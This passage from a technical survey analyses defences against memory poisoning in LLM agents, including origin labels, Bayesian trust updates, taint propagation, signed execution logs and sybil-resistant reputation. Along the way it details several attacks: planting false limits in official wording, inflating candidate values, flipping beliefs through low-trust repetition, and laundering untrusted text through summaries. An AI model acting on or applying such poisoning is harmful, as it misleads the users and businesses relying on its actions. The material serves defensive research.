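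Retrieving more entries to make room can also lower accuracy, even without an attack. On questions that needed facts from several sessions, it fell from 0.742 with 15 entries to 0.677 with 30 and 0.613 with 50, because the model counted plausible but irrelevant material.

*SAFE-Mem* (October 2026) is one of two designs that use an entry's origin to decide what the entry may do, instead of as a term in a score. It keeps a claim from an email or web page as a description of what that source said. Only records of the channel and the user's own words determine whether the agent may treat the claim as more than that. Planted content entered the store in 38.0% of attacks with GPT-5.6-terra and 57.6% with GPT-4o-mini, but it reached the context retrieved for the attacked request in only 1.1% and 2.8%. Without a defence, it reached that context in 30.2% and 55.7%. Attacks succeeded in 2.6% and 6.2%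 of cases with SAFE-Mem, so a few apparently worked by some other path.

Recall was higher than with no defence, whereas it collapsed in Karunanidhi's second store. That fits the purchasing example, where the useful fact is often just that a supplier quoted $1,100. The agent can still retrieve the quote when someone asks what the supplier said, but the supplier's statement about the company's spending limit has no authority. *SAFE-Mem* also tests attackers who know the design and reword their text. The strongest rewrite raised attack success by 8 to 20 percentage points against undefended agents on three models, and by at most 1.4 points against the defended ones. These results don't test a quota, but they suggest that an agent can keep untrusted content available for retrieval without treating it as true.

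The OpenClaw documentation describes a blunter rule in a product already in use. The default memory stores an origin class (owner, agent, untrusted or system) outside each piece of text, so nothing written in the text can raise its trust level. When a background process condenses memory, it drops untrusted and system items before it builds the model's prompt. This avoids having to choose a coefficient, but it also leaves every untrusted item that isn't poisoned out of the condensed notes. Tools with file access can still write to memory directly.

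### Trust weights in a belief update

With retrieval, the model has to resolve any conflict between entries. A memory system can instead resolve conflicts in code by keeping a probability for each possible value of a fact. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a system that does this for each attribute of each person or thing. For example, Nous might assign a probability of 0.95 to the company's spending limit being $5,000 and 0.05 to it being $9,000.

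Each new claim has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If there are n candidate values, Nous assumes that the claim would appear with probability r if the claimed value is true, and with probability (1 − r)/(n − 1) if some other particular value is true. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each value's previous probability by the probability of the claim given that value, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. With two candidates, a claim multiplies the odds of the claimed value by r/(1 − r). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each claim shifts the log-odds by

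ln(r / (1 − r))

The Bayesian update is useful only when r, the reliability assigned to each claim, varies between claims. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Singh replaced the update with a rule that keeps the newest value, and accuracy did not fall. Those conversations contain few contradictions, and the software had given every claim the same reliability. In a simulation full of contradictory claims, the Bayesian update with equal reliabilities picked the current value 67% of the time, while keeping the newest value was right 74% of the time. When the reliabilities matched each source's actual trustworthiness, the Bayesian update was right every time.

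### Trust inferred from wording

Singh first had a language model infer r from how each statement was phrased. Words like "I think" or "maybe" lowered r, and "confirmed" raised it. On 60 invented scenarios, confident statements received an average r of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. In the four groups of scenarios where the confident statements were usually the true ones, Nous scored 100%, compared with 67% for keeping the newest value and 90% for a language model that read every statement. In a fifth group, where the true statements were hedged and the false ones confident, Nous scored 0% and keeping the newest value scored 42%.

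An attacker can produce that fifth group on purpose. When Singh wrote a false claim in an official tone, "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the model gave it a reliability of 0.96. This shows that whoever writes the text controls a score based on its wording. Singh wrote both the attack and the rating instructions, so the result doesn't show that any particular product fails.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a fuller version of what Singh calls a content-based system. The system gives each entry a trust score between 0 and 1, stores only entries with high scores, and later ranks them by similarity and by a trust score that falls with age. The score depends on more than tone, but the attacker still writes most of what it measures.

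Other signals in the text can be just as fragile. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) re-implemented RAGuard, a filter that scores retrieved passages by how predictable their text is and how closely they match the query. They tested it on passages from a widely used attack, whose code puts the target question at the start of each passage. The filter missed 19% of them. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, which an attacker could also leave out, the filter missed 76%, and the retriever still found 93% of the passages.

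Origin is harder to forge, provided that the software records it correctly, which is the subject of the next section. Nous therefore sets the reliability of a claim to

r = min(origin trust, content trust)

Confident wording can no longer raise a claim's trust above the limit for its channel. The MongoDB message has a content trust of 0.96, but if it arrives from a web page with an origin trust of 0.2, it counts at 0.2. Content can still lower that trust, so a doubtful remark from the finance manager counts for less than a firm one.

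### The flood test

Singh then let an attacker repeat a false value up to 50 times against four trusted claims. The attacker's channel had an origin trust of 0.2. Each cell gives the attack success rate over 400 simulated trials.

| Rule | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Take the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
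| Update with trust from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Update with trust limited by origin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the finance manager states the $5,000 limit four times, each with a reliability of 0.9. With two candidate values and equal starting odds, each statement adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 to the log-odds of $5,000, or 8.79 in all. Each false claim with a reliability of 0.55 subtracts ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2007. After 43 such claims the total still slightly favours $5,000, and the 44th overturns it. At a reliability of 0.5, each false claim subtracts ln 1 = 0, so repeating it has no effect. Below 0.5 the subtracted amount is negative, so each false claim makes the true limit look more certain.

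Singh reports that the defence holds against any number of false claims from channels with a trust of 0.5 or less and fails above roughly 0.55. The 0.55 figure probably reflects the size of the flood. With the same assumed trusted claims, an attacker needs 55 false claims at a reliability of 0.54 and 220 at 0.51, so one who sends enough claims would also succeed between 0.5 and 0.55.

Singh assigned the trust levels by hand, which guaranteed that the planted claims had a low one, as in Karunanidhi's first test. Kumar and Sahaym had the same problem with their per-source trust score. In their benchmarks, the source's identity revealed exactly which documents were poisoned, so they do not count the score as a detection result. Singh's test shows how the arithmetic behaves once the labels are right. When Singh passed the same false claims through a tool that the agent trusted, attack success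 returned to 100%.

### More candidates lower the threshold

With more than two candidate values, a claim improves the odds of its value against any other particular value by the factor

r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

This is greater than 1 when r is greater than 1/n, so the threshold is 0.5 for two candidates, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten. The threshold falls because the doubt about a claim is spread over all the other values. If a source is right 20% of the time and nine other values share the remaining 80% equally, each of those gets less than 9%, so the claimed value is the best guess.

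This weakens the flood result, because Nous adds a candidate for each new value. An attacker on a channel with a trust of 0.2 could first claim eight different absurd limits. Those claims leave the odds between $5,000 and $9,000 unchanged but raise the number of candidates from two to ten. Each later claim of $9,000 then multiplies its odds against $5,000 by 0.2 × 9 / 0.8 = 2.25. If the four trusted claims arrived when there were only two candidates, eleven such claims overturn them, for a total of nineteen planted claims. Singh's flood repeats a single false value, so it doesn't cover this case. A developer could prevent this attack by giving no weight to any channel below a fixed trust level, however many candidates there are.

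### Claims that count against themselves

If a source's reliability is below the threshold, its claim counts as evidence that the claim is false. With two candidates, $5,000 and $9,000, r = 0.2 means that the source is wrong 80% of the time, so its claim of $9,000 is good evidence for $5,000. But a developer who gives web pages a trust of 0.2 usually means that they provide little evidence either way, which in this formula is r = 0.5.

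The difference harms honest corrections. If the limit has changed to $8,000 and the correction arrives through a channel with a trust of 0.3, each true message multiplies the odds of $8,000 against $5,000 by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so repeating the correction makes the agent less inclined to believe it. Singh measured how much the limit on origin trust reduces accuracy by sending true corrections through such a channel. Average accuracy on the contradiction scenarios fell from 100% to 54%, with 21% where there was a lot of conflicting noise and 88% where conflicts were sparse. Singh attributes the loss to giving good evidence too little weight, but some of it may well come from giving that evidence negative weight.

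The same property allows an attack that the flood test does not cover, in which an attacker gets a false limit accepted by repeating the true one. With two candidates, each repetition of the true $5,000 limit on a channel with a trust of 0.2 divides that limit's odds by four. The four trusted claims from before put those odds at 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1, and seven repetitions divide them by 4⁷ = 16,384, so the seventh makes the false limit of $9,000 more probable.

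The agent could close this route by treating any negative shift as zero. Claims below the threshold would then have no effect, and Singh's flood would still fail. A true correction from such a channel would no longer lower the agent's belief in the new limit, but it would not raise it either, so the agent would keep the old limit until someone it trusts confirmed the new one.

### Which rules limit total influence

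An additive trust term does not by itself limit an attacker's influence, meaning how much they can change an answer by adding a given number of entries. The penalty applies to each entry separately, so if one planted entry can outrank trusted entries despite the penalty, fifteen can do so and fill the retrieved set. The term limits influence only when the penalty exceeds the largest possible difference in similarity and there are enough trusted entries to fill every place. It then excludes all untrusted entries, which a plain filter does more transparently.

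Taking the minimum of origin and content trust limits the reliability of each claim but not the combined effect of many claims. If a channel's origin trust is above the threshold, enough repetition overturns any finite amount of trusted evidence. If it is below the threshold, repeating a value can't promote it, even when the source is honest and the value is true. No level of trust gives a channel some influence while capping the total.

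A cap on each source, which protected the median price in the earlier example, comes closer to that. If each source counts at most once for each value, the manager's four statements contribute 2.20 to the log-odds, and a supplier with a reliability of 0.55 contributes 0.20, however many emails it sends. It therefore takes eleven suppliers in agreement to outweigh the manager. An attacker's total influence is at most the cap times the number of sources they control. This is a real limit if identities are hard to create, and the section on false identities covers the case where they aren't.

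Sources can also be counted by vote. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) weights each source's vote by an estimate of how reliable the source is. As the number of adversarial sources rose from one to seven, accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 0.738 to 0.552 with weighted votes, and from 0.744 to 0.312 with equal votes. Weighting helped a great deal once there were several adversaries, but accuracy still fell.

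A cap has to take effect before the model reads the entries, because repetition influences models even when the entries are labelled as coming from one source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing, one from a government agency and one from a social media account. The models generally preferred the government's version. When the social media table appeared twice under the same account name, all 13 switched to it, and their preference shifted by an average of 30 percentage points. Using two different account names increased the shift only slightly, to 34 points. When a single table named both accounts, the shift was 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version.

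Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues also retrained one small model, which reduced the effect by up to 79% when combined with a suitable prompt. The test used multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, and newer models may be less affected by repetition. Still, merging entries from the same source in code takes little work compared with retraining, at least when the software can detect that two differently worded notes make the same claim.

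A quota limits how many retrieved entries an attacker can supply, even if the attacker has many identities on an untrusted channel. Whether it also limits the attacker's influence depends on how the entries are used after retrieval. If code takes the median of fifteen laptop prices, a quota of three untrusted prices keeps the attacker well short of the eight needed to control it. There is no such guarantee when a language model reads the same notes, as the results of Karunanidhi and of Mohanty and colleagues show at the same 20% share.

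As with the contamination fraction, only entries relevant to the question count. If only one of the twelve trusted notes gives the spending limit, three planted notes can outnumber it and still fit within a 20% quota. Keeping untrusted notes in the minority on that question would mean admitting none of them.

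## Recording where an entry came from, and how that record is lost

Trust weights, quotas and caps on each source depend on a correct record of where each entry came from. The memory software makes this record, called an origin label, when it stores an entry. It bases the label on the channel the text came through, such as the user's messages, an incoming email or a web page.

Suppose a supplier's email gives the company's spending limit as $9,000, and the purchasing assistant stores a note of it. The origin label is "incoming email". The note may also carry a signature, a code computed from the text and a secret key, which lets software confirm later that the holder of the key wrote the note and that the text hasn't changed since. The assistant signed this note with its own key, so the signature is valid. A derivation history lists the note's sources and, if complete, leads back to the email.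 None of these records shows whether the limit really is $9,000.

Origin labels are practical because software can assign them without knowing whether an entry is true. Karunanidhi points out that an entry may therefore be accurate or wrong whether it is labelled trusted or untrusted.

### How an untrusted entry comes to look trusted

Laundering means making content from an untrusted origin look as if it came from a trusted one. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes:

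- The agent's own summary: the assistant condenses a week of messages into the note "Orders up to $9,000 need no approval". The wording is now the agent's, and the link to the email may be gone.
- A trusted tool: the company's document search is a trusted tool, but it returns whatever the documents contain. If a supplier's file is among them, the false limit reaches the assistant from a trusted tool.
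- False agreement: the attacker plants several notes with the same limit, and a system that counts matching entries takes them as confirmation.

An attacker needs no special skill to use the summary route, because agents rewrite their notes anyway. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), six small language models wrote memories from material that included planted text. The prompt asked for helpful memories and did not mention sources. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use banking, travel and office tools, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. With one model, 99% of the memories had this fault but only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded, so a low attack success rate does not mean that source labels are being kept.

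Ordinary software can also lose an entry's origin before a model reads anything. Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined how nine coding agents summarise a conversation that has grown too long, in *Compaction Laundering*. Five of them first turn the conversation into plain text, where the only speaker labels are words that planted content can imitate. In tests with the agents' real summary prompts, a planted approval entered the summary as the user's statement 87% to 100% of the time. The other four agents keep the speaker in a separate field, and the same attack never worked on them.

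A better model can't undo this kind of loss. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise argues that, for memory in general, checking the wording of a retrieved entry cannot recover an origin that an earlier step discarded. Code can recover some lost origins if the original messages still exist. Dabirsiaghi compared the statements that summaries attributed to the user with what the user had typed. This caught 77% of the laundered statements and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content.

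### Tracing an entry's ancestors

A derivation history could prevent the summary route by passing the untrusted label on to the summary. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, built a system that does this. It signs every entry and records the entries in the prompt at the time of writing as the new entry's parents. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new text. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, with 2 for anything derived from an untrusted entry. The new entry takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents:

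label(c) = the largest label(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The developer sets the threshold τ. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link on a path from an untrusted entry is stronger than τ, the entry at the end of the path is untrusted too. The proof goes one link at a time, since each link stronger than τ passes on a label of at least 2. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the software checks the labels of the memories that led to it.

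MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks in a comparison with signatures alone. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which the writer had no registered key, but failed in the two where the agent had signed the poisoned entry itself.

But the theorem depends on the weights, and a language model may have to estimate them. Suppose it gives the first rewrite a weight of 0.9 and each later rewrite 0.7 times the previous weight. The first five weights are then 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216. With τ = 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth, because MemLineage treats an entry with no strongly linked parent as trusted. An attacker can also benefit if the agent writes a note without declaring its untrusted parent.

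Stricter settings close these gaps but also affect harmless entries. A developer can have the software refuse any sensitive action that rests on an entry without recorded parents, but it will then also refuse actions that rest on a reminder the user stored directly, since that has no recorded parents either. The software can instead give full weight to every entry in the prompt, so that no estimate is needed. Many harmless notes then inherit an untrusted label, so how the software uses that label becomes important.

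The crudest policy blocks every sensitive action while untrusted text is in the prompt. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, it blocked all 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Checking each parameter separately, such as a payment's recipient and amount, allowed 9 of the 13 and still blocked the attacker's value every time. A purchasing assistant needs the per-parameter check because it can hardly pay an invoice without a supplier's email in the prompt.

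### How TMA-NM works

Louck's design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), puts older rules from computer security to work in agent memory. One is the integrity principle that Kenneth Biba set out in 1977, under which less trustworthy input may not make an item more trusted. Passing an untrusted label on to everything made from the untrusted item is called taint propagation. TMA-NM works as follows:

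1. Label at write time. The software sets what an entry may do according to its channel. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform, and outside content has no authority at all.
2. Inherit the least trusted input. A summary of the manager's message and a supplier's email gets the email's label. The output of a tool gets the least trusted label among the arguments and memories that went into the call, so the software doesn't need to know what happens inside the tool.
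3. Check the value before acting. When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, a settings change or sending data out, the software takes the value that matters for security, for example the payee. If no untrusted entry among the retrieved ones supports that value, the action goes ahead.
4. Release it only with outside support. If an untrusted entry does support the value, the software requires two independent trusted sources for it or a fresh approval from the user. An approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works once. If the payee changes after the approval, the approval is void.

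The software also logs each decision in a chain of hashes, which reveals later tampering but doesn't block anything.

Suppose a supplier really changes its bank account and announces the change by email. The note recording the new account has no authority, so the assistant can't rely on it to pay into that account. It can still retrieve the note, tell the finance manager about it and ask for approval. A tight cap on low-trust channels might have prevented the note from being retrieved.

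Xu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same inheritance rule, which they call non-amplification. A summary may preserve information but may not raise its authority. They apply the rule to each claim separately, so a claim inherits authority only from the sources that support it. This should keep more legitimate notes from being marked as untrusted than labelling a whole summary by its least trusted input, but the software must correctly identify which sources support each claim.

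TMA-NM therefore still depends on a kind of derivation history, because a summary can inherit a label only if the software knows what went into it. Unlike a system that estimates influence, it counts every input it passes on, however little the input seems to matter. MemLineage comes close to this when it gives full weight to every entry in the prompt. Louck accepts that a derivation history with origin labels that nobody can launder would be an instance of TMA-NM rather than a rival to it.

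### What the three theorems cover

Louck modelled the memory cycle in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. The model includes an attacker who can use all three laundering routes. Its security condition is that no entry of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action without two independent trusted sources or a fresh user approval.

A defence D gives each entry x a level of authority. Louck calls the defence malleable if the attacker can raise that level by laundering, that is, if

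D(t(x)) > D(x)

for some entry x and some sequence t of laundering steps. The three theorems concern this model:

- Insufficiency: any rule that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that laundering can cut, is malleable and leads to a breach. The shortest example is to store an untrusted entry, paraphrase it and act on it.
- Necessity: if the software doesn't fix the origin when it writes the entry, the model reaches a breach.
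- Sufficiency: with labels fixed at write time and the release rule in place, no reachable state breaks the security condition.

A model checker, a program that checks every state a system can reach, verified these results for three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. For the sufficiency theorem, it checked 3,270 reachable states.

Real stores are far larger, so Louck also ran the checker from every state that meets a slightly stronger condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks that condition. The extension to any number of entries and sessions rests on a hand-written argument that none of the four possible steps (writing, paraphrasing, raising an entry's authority and acting) depends on how many slots or sessions there are. No fully machine-checked proof of the general case exists yet.

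The hand argument is short and convincing, partly because the model assumes a good deal. In the model, paraphrasing changes an entry's content and links but not its origin, and the condition for acting is the same as the security condition. The sufficiency theorem therefore shows that an attacker can't get around the rule while the labels are correct, but it doesn't show that real software keeps them correct.

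### The benchmark

Louck tested the design on eight language models from six companies, with 24 attempts per model for the direct attack and for each laundering route. Only actions count as successes here, not false answers. The table gives percentages over all eight models.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
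| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Derivation history | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Single-session controls that assume clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but did no better than an undefended agent once the content had been laundered. The 47% attack success rate for derivation histories is an average of very different results. Without a defence, 74% of attacks through summaries succeeded, 68% through trusted tools and 61% through false agreement. Derivation histories stopped only the false-agreement attacks, reducing their success rate to 0%, so the average was (74 + 68 + 0) / 3, or about 47%.

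This test tracked derivation history with a simplified rule modelled on MemLineage, not the full system. The rule trusts an entry when laundering has cut the link to its source. MemLineage itself, with full weight on every entry in the prompt, might well have kept the link between a summary and its source. On three models, Louck tried a stricter rule that refuses any entry whose history is uncertain. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still worked because those entries had a real link to a trusted tool. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose history was uncertain.

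Content scoring might have failed because of a badly chosen threshold. To test this, Louck had three models rate memory entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and tried different cutoffs for blocking them. The test used 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate episodes.

| Score at which entries are blocked | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundered attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
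| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

No threshold was both safe and useful. The only one that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and the lowest one that allowed every legitimate action let through about a quarter of the attacks. Laundered and honest entries both look harmless, so their scores overlap. The percentages are rough because there were only 27 legitimate episodes, but the overlap is too large to be due to chance.

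The 0% for TMA-NM largely follows from the design, because the rule is deterministic and the benchmark supplies correct labels. A test with the memory system Mem0 is more informative, because Mem0 rewrites what it stores. Louck kept the labels in a separate record that the rewriting couldn't change. Attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without a defence and in none of 96 with TMA-NM. TMA-NM also allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, as many as the undefended agent.

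The 100% for legitimate actions covers only those that two trusted sources had confirmed. Without that confirmation, TMA-NM always asked the user first. It is unknown how often a company has two independent sources for a routine payment, and Louck leaves that question to future work. If payments rarely have two such sources, the finance manager will get many confirmation requests and may start approving them without looking. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that trick a real user into confirming.

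### When the labels are wrong

Louck's guarantee assumes that the software identifies each channel correctly, but two widely used products have failed to do so. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every case the software stored the model-written summary as a message from the user. Codex was one of the four agents that never turned planted text into a user statement in Dabirsiaghi's tests, but its software assigns the whole summary to the user one step later. A memory system that took its labels from message roles would give everything in that summary the user's authority.

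Fei and colleagues measured the effect on Progent, a tool that sets an agent's permissions based on the user's request. In their test, the user gave the landlord's account number, a planted notice gave a different one as plain data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when it worked from the summary, and in none when it worked from the user's own words.

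The models that wrote the summaries usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data, because a false account number looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains this. Let p_L be the probability that a check accepts a genuine record and p_A the probability that it accepts a forged one. If the check sees only text, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between everything the check reads when the record is genuine and what it reads when the record is forged. It ranges from 0, when the two cases are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. At 0, the check must accept forged records as often as genuine ones.

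Their remedy is to let the agent read the summary but give the permission check only the user's original messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and keeps unchanged. In 40 test episodes with attacks, the agent read the summary and no attacker action succeeded. The check also requires the complete list of messages in the right order, which origin labels alone don't guarantee. If the finance manager approves a purchase and later cancels it, the approval is still correctly labeled even if the cancellation goes missing. In October 2026, OpenAI changed the component that reviews Codex's actions so that it attributes summaries to the assistant.

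Missing labels do less harm than false ones. Xu and colleagues removed or falsified some of the records their defence relies on. When 20% of the origin records were missing, the software treated the entries without a record as untrusted, so no attack succeeded. However, it completed only 81.4% of the legitimate tasks. When 10% of the user confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

### When the confirming sources aren't independent

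The release rule needs two sources that an attacker can't control together. Louck tested this on three models by compromising some of the trusted sources. Attacks failed with one compromised source but succeeded 67% of the time with two. Requiring a third confirmation brought the success rate back to 0%.

Two sources can depend on the same provider, which is harder to notice. When the software simply counted sources, it treated the pair as independent, and 67% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when it had a record of the shared provider and counted the pair as one. In a company, the supplier register and the accounts system may both have copied a bank account number from the same email, and the software won't detect this unless someone has recorded it. Attackers can also create false identities to pose as independent sources, which the next section covers.

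The two-source rule applies only to values from untrusted entries. Louck notes that a value from a trusted tool needs no confirmation, so an attacker who controls such a tool could apparently supply a false account number directly.

### Answers and skipped steps

TMA-NM protects the assistant's actions but not its answers. Louck reports that planted entries still distorted answers under every defence in the benchmark, including TMA-NM. If an employee asks what the spending limit is, the assistant may still say $9,000, and the employee may then place the order without asking a director. Under the design, the assistant should show the entry's origin beside such an answer, but this helps only if the employee notices it.

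The spending limit shows another gap, even when the assistant places the order itself. If an employee asks for $8,000 worth of laptops, the amount comes from the user, and the payee may come from the supplier register. The planted note changes neither value and only leads the assistant to skip the director's approval. Louck's check looks for untrusted entries behind the values in an action, so it would probably find none and let the order through.

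### A signature doesn't make an entry true

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) addresses skipped steps. The attacker controls a plugin with permission to write to memory, and plants notes claiming that the agent has already carried out a required safety check. The notes carry valid signatures because an authorised component wrote them. Rahman and Kim object that a signature shows who wrote an entry, but not that it is true.

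Rahman and Kim tested this in three settings: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. They counted an attack as successful if the agent skipped the safety step with the planted notes but performed it without them. When the notes were worded to look ordinary, attacks succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 44% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, despite a signature-based defence in the style of SMSR (covered in a later section). The rates were practically the same with no defence. Rahman and Kim suggest that the smaller Llama model often missed what the notes implied. Attacks with cruder notes succeeded every time on all three models.

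Their own defence, PoEM, keeps a separate log of the safety steps that the agent has really carried out. Only the trusted code that performs those steps can write to it. Each record i names the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ and the step number sᵢ, and carries a code that also depends on the previous record:

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a message authentication code with a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't add or alter a record unnoticed. When the agent proposes to skip a step, the software looks for a record of that step for the same subject. If there is none, the agent has to perform the step, whatever its memory contains.

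None of the 300 attempts with ordinary-looking notes succeeded against PoEM on any of the three models, and the agents could still skip 99% to 100% of the steps they had really completed. Always performing the step also stopped every attack, but it removed all the legitimate skips. The log therefore mainly saves repeated work, and where a safety step takes little work or is rarely needed, performing it every time may be simpler.

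For the purchasing assistant, such a log would defeat a forged note claiming that the director had already approved the laptops. It can't establish whether the limit is $5,000 or $9,000, because it records events, not company rules. If the software required a record of approval for every order, the false limit would no longer matter, but the director would have to approve even a $20 cable. To exempt small orders safely, the developer would have to keep the limit outside the memory, in code or a protected setting.

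Rahman and Kim list other limits. PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and it fails if an attacker obtains the key. A past check also counts indefinitely unless the developer sets an expiry date. If the assistant verified a supplier's bank details in January, the supplier would still pass in June, even if the details had changed since then.

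## Earning trust from a track record, and the problem of false identities

An origin label records who supplied an entry, but not how often that source has been right. Developers can set trust levels by hand, as with the fixed tiers described earlier, or the software can learn them by comparing a source's past statements with what later proved true. Recommender systems, which suggest films, articles or products based on other users' ratings, faced this problem long before agents did, because sellers gain from false ratings.

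### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a rule under which a source can move a prediction only as far as its record allows. Suppose the purchasing assistant wants to know whether a delivery will arrive on time, and a source with reputation R offers an opinion. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the rule works like this:

1. Before hearing from the source, the software has a forecast q, the probability that the delivery will be on time.
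2. The source gives its own probability s. The software moves the forecast part of the way, to q′ = (1 − β)q + βs, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. Once the result is known, the software sets o to 1 (on time) or 0 (late) and adds β[(o − q)² − (o − s)²] to R.

A source gains reputation when it is closer to the truth than the existing forecast, loses reputation when it is further away, and gains none by repeating that forecast.

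The damage is limited because the squared error curves upwards, so the error of a blended forecast is never more than the same blend of the two separate errors. A report that raises R therefore improves the forecast by at least that amount, and a report that lowers R worsens it by at most that amount. R can't drop below zero, since β is never more than R and the two squared errors never differ by more than 1. So over any number of reports, the source's net damage is at most the reputation it started with.

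In their 2008 letter *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n identities can do at most c damage in total. The limiter achieves this, under mild assumptions about the attack, by starting every identity with a reputation of c/n.

### Twenty true reports, then lies

Suppose a source starts with a reputation of 0.01, always claims to be certain, and tells the truth twenty times before it starts lying. The assistant's own forecast is 50% every time. The third column shows the probability the assistant gives to the source's claim after hearing it.

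| Report | Reputation before | Belief in the claim | Change in squared error | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (true) | 0.010 | 50.5% | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| 10th (true) | 0.075 | 53.7% | −0.036 | 0.093 |
| 20th (true) | 0.694 | 84.7% | −0.227 | 0.867 |
| 21st (false) | 0.867 | 93.4% | +0.622 | 0.217 |
| 22nd (false) | 0.217 | 60.8% | +0.120 | 0.054 |
| 23rd (false) | 0.054 | 52.7% | +0.028 | 0.014 |

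Each true report multiplies the reputation by 1.25, and each lie divides it by four. The three lies add 0.77 to the total error, and any number of further lies would together add less than 0.01. The twenty true reports had already reduced the error by 1.38, so it is still lower than if the assistant had ignored every report.

However, the first lie works almost perfectly. Resnick and Sami deliberately accept this, limiting net damage over all items rather than damage on each one, because a fixed cap per item would discard more information from honest sources.

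Honest newcomers also lose influence, because the software largely ignores their early reports too. In this example, a source needs 21 correct reports before it has full influence. If the developer expects a hundred times as many false identities and lowers the starting reputation to 0.0001, it needs 42, and at 0.000001 it needs 62. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest source is at most of order log(n/c), and that every (n, c)-robust system must lose that much in the worst case. A random guesser can look well informed for a while, so a system that limits the influence of guessers must also limit the influence of informed newcomers. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of false identities, because it would have to ignore everyone.

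### Trust only for votes that helped

Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, studied a setting where a user, Alice, repeatedly picks one item from a set, such as a news story, and then says whether it was good. Other identities vote for items they like. DSybil keeps a trust value for each of these identities, starting at zero, and applies four rules:

- If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, DSybil recommends that item. If no item reaches the threshold, it picks one at random.
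- If a randomly picked item turns out to be good, DSybil doubles its voters' trust. Voters who had none share a fixed amount of starting trust.
- If any recommended item turns out to be bad, its voters lose half their trust.
- If an item that reached the threshold turns out to be good, nobody gains trust.

The last rule stops attackers from earning trust by voting for items that Alice would have received anyway. Yu and colleagues point out that the common alternative of rewarding the earliest voters doesn't prevent this, because false identities can rush to vote first for an obvious favourite. The influence limiter seems open to the same trick, since it credits whoever moves the forecast first. Yu and colleagues also reject trial periods. If an identity must cast ten good votes before its votes count, an attacker can cast ten and then cheat, and those ten don't help Alice because the system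 ignores them.

With the settings that Yu and colleagues chose, the expected number of bad recommendations is at most

((1 + 2p) / (p · f)) · D · log₂(4(W + M)), with the logarithm rounded up.

Here p is the smallest share of good items in any set, W is the largest number of honest voters on any one item, and M is the largest number of false voters on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest voters with Alice's taste who together voted for a fraction f of the good items. With p = 0.5, f = 0.6 and D = 5, a million false voters per item can cause about 733 bad recommendations over the whole time Alice uses the system, and ten billion can cause 1,200.

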